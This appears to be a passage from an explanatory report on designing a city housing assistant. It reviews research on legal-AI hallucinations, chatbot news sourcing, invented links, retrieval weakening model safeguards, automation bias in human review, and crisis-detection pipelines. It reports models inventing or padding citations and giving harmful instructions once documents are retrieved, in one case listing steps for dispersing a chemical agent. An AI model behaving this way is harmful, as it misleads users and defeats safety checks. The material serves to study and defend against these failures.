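Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering, and GPT-4 without documents. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing the results. Legal experts graded each answer by hand. The last two columns of the table can be derived from the first two.

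| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low mainly because it gave so few complete answers. It searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, so it often lacked the relevant law. When it and the Westlaw tool did respond, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Buyers should ask how often a tool is wrong when it answers, as well as how often it is wrong overall.

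Answer length explains part of the gap in error rates between Westlaw and Lexis. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and longer answers leave more room for errors. If Lexis's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same number of errors per word as before, about 26% would have contained an error, still well below Westlaw's 33%. For the housing assistant, a short answer to the question asked is safer than a full account of the scheme, and easier for a tenant to check.

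The comparison with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the commercial tools may differ from it in other ways. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have increased its errors. They ran the questions between March and May 2024, so the percentages describe old products, though the kinds of error are more likely to remain relevant. Magesh and colleagues consider a tool's misreading of a real case more dangerous than an invented case, because someone has to open the source and read it closely to catch the error.

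### Chatbots and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised a much larger test of consumer products. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. The broadcasters asked these questions in May and June 2025, and each told the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible.

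The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The sourcing figure combines several faults, including missing links, links that don't support the claim and unverifiable statements about where information came from, so it isn't a rate of unsupported claims.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figures fall to about 34% for any significant problem and 18% for sourcing. Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name while linking to a different source or giving no link. The EBU and BBC think Gemini may have named the broadcaster without using its articles because the prompt asked for that broadcaster's reporting. An instruction to "always cite the official rules" could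 have the same effect on the housing assistant.

Other chatbots added links that made an answer look better researched than it was. Finland's public broadcaster called these "ceremonial citations". In one answer, Perplexity listed nine articles from a Belgian broadcaster but referred to only three. The other six included stories about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Significant problems other than sourcing were most common in questions about changing events. They affected 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An application could therefore abstain more readily when the facts change quickly.

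These grades come from people with a stake in the result. The journalists worked for the broadcasters that the chatbots were quoting, and some Canadian participants are suing OpenAI over copyright. But many of the faults, such as dead links and altered quotations, don't depend on a journalist's opinion. The study also didn't compare the chatbots' answers with what users would have found through an ordinary search.

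The chatbots were already improving in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but the chatbots have changed a great deal since the test.

A newer test compared chatbots with search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked both about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Those summaries also draw on retrieved pages, so retrieval alone doesn't explain the chatbots'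 success.

A source can be real and correctly quoted but still be a poor one. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found chatbots drawing on Russian state outlets under sanctions. The housing assistant can avoid this problem by searching only documents the city has chosen, but the city then has to keep that collection accurate and complete.

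### Invented links and how to remove them

Whether the source exists is the simplest of the three questions and the easiest to automate. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. If a link failed, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as outdated if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

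Each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its links. The pooled rate was higher for the research agents (10.7%) than for the models with search (4.8%), largely because Google's Gemini agent produced 73% of the agents' links and had the highest rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the search models. The difference between these two agents is therefore much clearer than any general difference between agents and models with search.

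Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative, partly because they excluded pages that block automated visits. But the rates could also be too high, since a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented if it later disappears. The per-system counts add up to 23,269 links, while the paper's summary gives 53,090 for this part of the study.

In a second test with three newer models, the share of broken links varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were broken in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, where a bad citation may do readers more harm. These figures include outdated links as well as invented ones. Links from systems that supplied more of them were not more reliable.

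To correct the problem, the researchers gave the models a small program that tests a link and checks the archive. The models could run it while writing and replace any link that failed. On 435 questions, broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were invented after correction, which can't be right if only 0.6% were broken. Either figure would be a large improvement.

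The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or accessible. Correction worked less well with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, which kept proposing links the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work.

The housing assistant doesn't need this loop. Its model can output only a passage number, and software can look up the link for that passage and reject any number that wasn't in the prompt. This rules out invented links, but neither this design nor a link checker would stop the model from citing rule 14 for something it doesn't support.

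### Why grounding doesn't stop harmful answers

Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe, even when the documents are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. A guard model judged whether the answers were safe. Retrieval greatly increased unsafe answers in eight of the eleven models.

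Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Harmful documents can't explain most of this rise. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained material that two judge models both considered unsafe, and with the other 94.7% the rate was still 7.9%:

unsafe answers from safe documents = 94.7% × 7.9% = 7.5% of all questions

unsafe answers from unsafe documents = 5.3% × 31.5% = 1.7% of all questions

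More than four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers therefore came from document sets that the judges considered safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust. It gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without documents and 0.7% with safe documents, but 6.8% with unsafe ones.

An and colleagues found two patterns in the examples they examined. Some models put harmless information to harmful use. For example, a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS became advice on avoiding pursuit. Others didn't follow the instruction to use only the documents, and added dangerous details from their training. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to detect the danger in a request to summarise sources because it doesn't resemble the requests they are trained to refuse. They didn't test this explanation directly.

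Some of the "unsafe" answers may also have been acceptable. The forbidden categories included tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law, and a benefits assistant has to say things that come close to both.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes by controlling which documents the models received. The study gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often each model correctly answered the harmful questions.

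| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Correct answers aren't always harmful, since some of these answers described historical events. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore measured harm separately, by majority vote of three guard models. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low, while Qwen's stayed clearly higher than without documents. In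 one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related documents, its response noted that they lacked the answer but still listed steps.

The newer test supports only part of the finding by An and colleagues. They found that safe documents made most of their models less safe, but in the newer test this was the exception. The studies used different models, questions and judges, and some of the "safe" Wikipedia paragraphs in the earlier one may have contained parts of an answer. Random documents produced the safest results, which counts against the idea that a longer prompt weakens a model's safeguards by itself. But many of those results were safe because the model lacked information, and a model that declines because its documents are irrelevant may comply when the search finds relevant ones.

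Both studies show that a model's refusal rate without retrieval is a poor guide to its behaviour with retrieval. The city should test the housing assistant with its search switched on and its own documents in the index. It should also consider what those documents could reveal. For example, a manual that teaches investigators how to detect undeclared lodgers is accurate and legitimate, but the assistant could turn it into advice on hiding a lodger. Tenants rarely need the manual, so the city can leave it out of the collection. The city still needs to filter the final answer and test that filter with retrieved text included.

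### Whose rules and languages the collection covers

A collection usually covers common cases better than rare ones. The city may have ten leaflets for tenants with one steady job and nothing for somebody who looks after a relative in two homes. The assistant would then abstain more often for carers, or apply a rule that wasn't written for them. Full Fact found a similar problem when rules differed between the four nations of the United Kingdom. Several chatbots presented one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. Labelling documents by area helps only if the application knows where the tenant lives or asks her.

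Language affects both the search and the citation. If the rules exist only in English, a search by meaning may still find them when a tenant asks in Somali, but it may be less accurate. Even when it finds the right rule, the citation links to a page the tenant may not be able to read. The city could translate the most important rules, index each translation with its original, and update both on the same day. Otherwise the system could give Somali speakers an outdated rule and correctly cite the outdated translation.

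In the news study, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 combinations of broadcaster and language. That spread is too wide to be due to chance alone, even with only about 120 answers per combination. If every true rate were 45%, nearly all of the results would fall between about 36% and 54%. However, the EBU and BBC warn that they didn't design the study to compare languages, and journalists in some countries may have graded more strictly than those in others.

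Missing links are a more objective measure because software can count them without a journalist's judgement. Chatbots were significantly less likely to leave out links altogether when they answered in English. Georgia's broadcaster reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries even though it had asked for its own reporting. These results concern news, so they can't show how much worse a benefits service would be for people who use languages other than English.

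The city can build its own test from its documents. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions about public services in the United Kingdom, with answers based entirely on the government's website. The Open Data Institute used it to test eleven models and found that both small and large ones could do the task, but that high variance undermined trust in them. Because every question in this kind of test comes from a page that contains the answer, the test can't show what happens when a tenant asks about a situation that no page covers.

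The city should therefore add questions from carers, disabled tenants and people new to the country, and ask each question in every language it serves. For each group, reviewers should record how often the assistant abstained, how often the cited passage supported the answer and how often the answer was right. If the assistant abstained on 5% of questions in English and 20% in Somali, Somali speakers would get a worse service even if every answer it gave were correct.

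## Human review of AI outputs

Some wrong answers will get past every automatic check. If the assistant cites rule 14 for a claim the rule doesn't support, and the model that checks citations makes the same mistake, the tenant will see a wrong answer that cites a real rule. A caseworker who knows the rules could stop that answer, but only with the right information, enough time to read it, and the authority to change the result.

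### Four forms of review

The city could have caseworkers approve every output, check the conversations the filter flags, check a random sample, or review cases that tenants appeal.

| Form of review | What the caseworker sees | Time available | What the caseworker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | The draft answer or completed form | A few minutes, while the tenant waits | The draft, before it takes effect |
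| Flagged cases | The conversation, and perhaps the filter's score | A few minutes, if the application holds the answer | The answer, or whether the tenant receives it |
| A sample | The whole conversation, usually after it has ended | As much as the city will pay for | The assistant's instructions, documents or filter |
| Appeal | The log, the tenant's objection and any new evidence | Days or weeks | The decision and some of its effects, such as a penalty |

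Having staff approve every output suits rare and serious steps, such as the change-of-circumstances form, but not ordinary conversations. Reviewing 100,000 conversations a month at four minutes each would take about 6,670 hours. That is the full-time work of 44 caseworkers at 150 hours each, who could answer the questions themselves instead.

Sampling takes much less time but rarely finds a seriously harmful answer, because only about one in 4,900 conversations that pass the filter contains one. It is much better at revealing common faults. Caseworkers who spent 33 hours a month reading 500 conversations would see an error that affects 2% of answers, such as an outdated phone number, about ten times.

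An appeal can bring in facts missing from the conversation, for example that the tenant's son has since become a full-time student. But the tenant will appeal only if she realises that something is wrong. A different caseworker should decide the appeal, because the one who approved the original form may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

### The cost of reviewing flagged conversations

The filter in the running example flags 1,178 conversations a month, of which 180 are harmful and 998 are harmless.

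review time = 1,178 × 4 minutes = 79 hours a month

This is about half of one caseworker's time, although a tenant in immediate danger needs a faster route than this queue. Suppose the caseworkers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations:

harmful answers stopped = 180 × 80% = 144

harmful answers that reach tenants = 20 missed by the filter + 36 released by caseworkers = 56

Suppose they also wrongly stop 5%, or 50, of the harmless conversations. The city can then compare review with blocking everything the filter flags.

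| What happens to flagged conversations | Harmful answers that reach tenants | Legitimate answers lost | Caseworkers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 0 | 0 hours |
| The application blocks them all | 20 | 998 | 0 hours |
| Caseworkers review them all | 56 | 50 | 79 hours |

Compared with automatic blocking, human review lets through 36 more harmful answers but also allows 948 more legitimate ones, so its main benefit here is to reduce over-blocking. If the city considers a harmful answer 50 times as bad as a lost legitimate one, it would do better to block automatically, unless its caseworkers can recognise about 90% of the harmful conversations. Counting the caseworkers' time and the tenants' wait would further favour automatic blocking.

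### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias could push the recognition rate well below 80%. Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025 and published in NEJM AI in May 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received the advice unchanged. For the other group, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

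Physicians given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

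The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better alone. Some of the gap may also reflect the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial also had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that this training didn't prevent the problem, but not that training is useless.

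Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong, a far higher error rate than in clinical products, so the experiment can't predict how often radiologists are misled in a real clinic.

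Reviewers may also be less careful when a system flags nothing. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose images with an unusually high share of AI errors. The result is still a reason to mix flagged and unflagged conversations in the city's monthly sample and to hide the filter's verdict until the caseworker has decided.

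Advice from people can cause this problem too. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. A second caseworker who has seen the first one's opinion may therefore add less protection than the city expects.

### Warnings, corrections and rewards

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested whether warnings could help. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. A control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for the advice. The rating was the average of scores from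 three language models of different families.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, but the benefit could be quite small. The researchers tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case warning together, so either might account for the gain. They also planted the errors, which other models may detect more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which they may also make.

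For the housing assistant, other models could rate each draft and show the caseworker the rating as a colour. The city would need to check whether caseworkers still read the drafts marked green, because they could come to trust the rating as uncritically as the physicians trusted the advice.

The review screen can also change people's decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check emissions figures that the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI's readings of company reports. Some participants only had to mark each figure right or wrong, while others also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one.

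The people who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't, as the researchers had predicted. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy didn't differ in an analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors.

That shift could harm the city. In the experiment, four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, whereas only 15% of the flagged conversations are harmful. If caseworkers can release an answer with one click but have to write a new one to stop it, they may release more harmful answers. Their overall accuracy could still rise, because they would also stop fewer harmless ones. A better screen would let them stop an answer with one click and leave the rewriting to a colleague.

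Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. This made no clear difference, though a larger bonus might have. Attitudes to AI mattered more, and among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed AI favourably but also rejected more correct figures.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Harmful errors in housing answers are more like the second kind. The assistant may copy the 10% reduction correctly but be wrong about who is exempt, so reviewers need to know the housing rules well.

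### Assistance that made reviewers better

Other studies show that AI can make human review more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the main trial court in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted one. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, and 10% had errors that should have led the court to reduce the amount. The court's legal staff spend about four minutes on each case, the same as the caseworkers in the housing example.

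The researchers built an assistant that goes through the legal requirements one at a time. It retrieves pages from the case file and extracts quotations. Ordinary software then checks whether those quotations appear in the original documents, and the model writes its recommendation using only the ones the software found. The reviewer sees "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with the evidence beside it and makes the decision.

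In a controlled trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, either with the assistant or without it. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They took less time on all seven requirements, and 24% to 34% less on the five where the difference was statistically clear.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims. The evidence that they caught more bad claims is weaker, because there were few to catch. In 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for too much, the share that students caught rose from 61% to 94%. In 11 reviews with the most serious defects, it rose from 73% to 82%, a difference of one case. The share caught fell slightly for mistakes about the debtor's address.

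The students accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist that court staff don't normally use. If they ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Experienced staff with four minutes might benefit more or less than the students.

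Advice helped here but misled the physicians partly because its accuracy differed. The court assistant was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, while Qazi and colleagues deliberately made half of the physicians' advice wrong. The tasks also differ in how easily a person can check the advice. A student can compare a payment date with the highlighted line in a bank record within seconds, but checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one.

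Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for the mixed results in medicine but calls it an untested hypothesis. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The system marked places on an image that a radiologist could inspect. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently failed to benefit from much good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

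The city could apply the same idea by showing the caseworker the tenant's sentence "he is taking an evening course" next to the words "full-time student" in rule 14. A general explanation that the answer "follows the rules" would give the caseworker nothing to check.

Some reassuring evidence also comes from ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real consultations, in which some physicians received assessments from a chatbot. When the researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes who had received one, they did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes could also be similar because the physicians ignored the chatbot or because its assessments usually matched their own. The notes also can't show which physicians would have caught a serious mistake.

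### Drafts of messages to patients

Many American clinicians now use a system that comes close to requiring human approval of every output. When a patient sends a question through a hospital's website, a model drafts a reply, and the clinician can send it, edit it or write something else. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of such drafts, including some drafts in live use.

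In the live pilots that reported a rate, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the AI-drafted replies. In one pilot, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later review, included 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found low use in live pilots and a nearly universal need for edits. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the model drafted a 103-word reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain, and the physician sent 59 words.

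The drafts haven't reliably saved time. One pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, physicians spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. A New York University study found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might cancel it out. A 2026 Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

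Frequent editing does not necessarily mean that clinicians read the drafts carefully, since they can shorten a draft and make it friendlier without noticing that it recommends the wrong thing. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians drafts that contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's summary of the results, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The live pilots would not have revealed this because they mostly counted edits and time.

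If the housing caseworkers missed two-thirds of the harmful conversations in their queue, they would stop 60 of the 180, and 140 of the original 200 harmful answers would reach tenants. They might do better than the physicians because they review conversations already flagged as possibly harmful. But five out of six flags are false alarms, so the caseworkers could learn to discount them.

Human review has worked much better for notes written by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what happened, while someone reading a message about a stranger has only the record. Omissions are still hard to find because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.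 In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

A caseworker faces the same difficulty when an answer leaves out the tenant's duty to report her son's arrival. A short list of points that every answer on the subject must cover would help, since the caseworker could check the draft against it.

### Prejudice and selective trust

Caseworkers' own prejudices can make final decisions unfair even when the assistant's recommendations are fair. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends against an emergency payment for 30 tenants in each of two groups. If caseworkers correct 24 of these mistakes in one group and 12 in the other, 6 tenants in the first group and 18 in the second will wrongly go without the money. An audit of the assistant alone would find no difference between the groups. Caseworkers can also correct a bias in the assistant, so the city has to test the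 final decisions as well as the recommendations.

Worledge and colleagues tested only part of this. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 court cases with names that suggested different races and sexes, and the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. They think this is partly because the questions were narrow and factual. The test didn't include the people who would act on the assistant's recommendations.

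Goh, Bunning and colleagues used a design that does include them in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023). The researchers showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians made their decisions, received advice from GPT-4 and then could reconsider. The city could do the same with matched applications from Anna Clark and Amina Warsame. It could separate existing prejudice from a tendency to follow harsh advice more readily for one group by recording each decision before and after the caseworker sees the recommendation.

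In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about the AI's bias would help. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or refuse parole to invented candidates based on altered records of real defendants. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. They simulated the recommendations and charts, and balanced the recommendations so that they carried no useful information.

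Accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout. The charts didn't significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use. But the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points to 16.7 with recommendations, and to 11.1 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

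The unequal number of decisions offers a simpler explanation. The researchers ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so chance errors couldn't cancel out, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. For somebody who is right 60% of the time and treats both groups identically, the expected gap can be estimated as:

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ number of decisions)

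| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected from chance alone | Gap observed, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | about 28 points | 26.6 points |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | about 20 points | 16.7 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | about 14 points | 11.1 points |

Chance alone could therefore produce a fall about as large as the one in the experiment. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. A new trial with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the matter. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that bias charts make reviewers fairer.

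### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

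The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. A European city would therefore probably face this duty if its assistant recommended who should get emergency payments, but probably not if the assistant only explained the rules.

The duty does not yet apply. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, including most medical devices that use AI, the start date is now August 2, 2028.

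Sánchez warns that an organisation could satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by having someone countersign recommendations without examining them. The organisation could monitor how often reviewers override the system, but this rate is hard to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept everything, or that the system is nearly always right. A high rate may come from careful reviewers or from tired ones who dismiss every alert.

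The city could measure its caseworkers' recognition rate directly by adding invented harmful conversations to their queue. If they caught 80 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. With only 20 test cases, the same 80% would give a range of roughly 58% to 92%, too wide to tell whether review does better than automatic blocking. The city should include some test cases in the minority dialect. It should also tell caseworkers that it uses test conversations, but not which ones they are.

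## Conversations with users in distress and with minors

Late one evening, a tenant writes to the housing assistant that she has received an eviction notice and can't go on. A caseworker who reads the conversation the next morning may be too late to help her. A content filter could block her message at once because it suggests suicide, but she would then get an error message in reply to a plea for help. For such conversations, builders therefore use a pattern in which the application still answers, but changes how it answers and tries to bring in a person.

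### From a sign of risk to human help

A classifier reads the conversation and scores it for signs of risk. If the score passes a threshold, the application has a more cautious model write the next answer or uses a script written by clinicians. The answer should respond to what the user said, leave out anything that could help them hurt themselves, and include a crisis line number. Some products also alert a relative or a trained reviewer.

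ChatGPT combines most of these steps. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time.

Alerts to someone outside the conversation came later for adults than for minors. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to complete within an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious risk, the contact receives a short message without any transcript.

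These steps need different thresholds. If the housing assistant adds a crisis number by mistake, the tenant still gets her answer about the eviction notice, whereas mistakenly alerting her sister reveals something private that may also be untrue. The city could therefore add the number at a low score and alert somebody only after a person has read the conversation.

### Risk that builds over many messages

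A question about who takes over a tenancy when somebody dies is routine, and the assistant should answer it. But if the tenant wrote twenty messages earlier that she was tired of being a burden, the question may be a sign that she is considering suicide. A filter that scores each message separately could let both through.

Lowering the threshold is a poor solution, because every extra message is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent. In a conversation of 200 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

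1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe conversations in which each answer is acceptable but the model gradually takes on an unsuitable role, such as giving advice it should leave to a professional. They add a second model that checks each draft against a set of rules and the conversation so far, then filters the draft, requests a new one or changes the subject. They have used this design for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. It offers no absolute guarantee, because the second model has to estimate the user's state and social norms are hard to write as rules.

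Warning signs may also be spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false summary could make ChatGPT too cautious in a later conversation.

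OpenAI reports that its May 2026 updates improved safe responses within long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

The most detailed figures on this pattern come from an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. The table shows the results reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

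| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
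| Answers that passed an automated test, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

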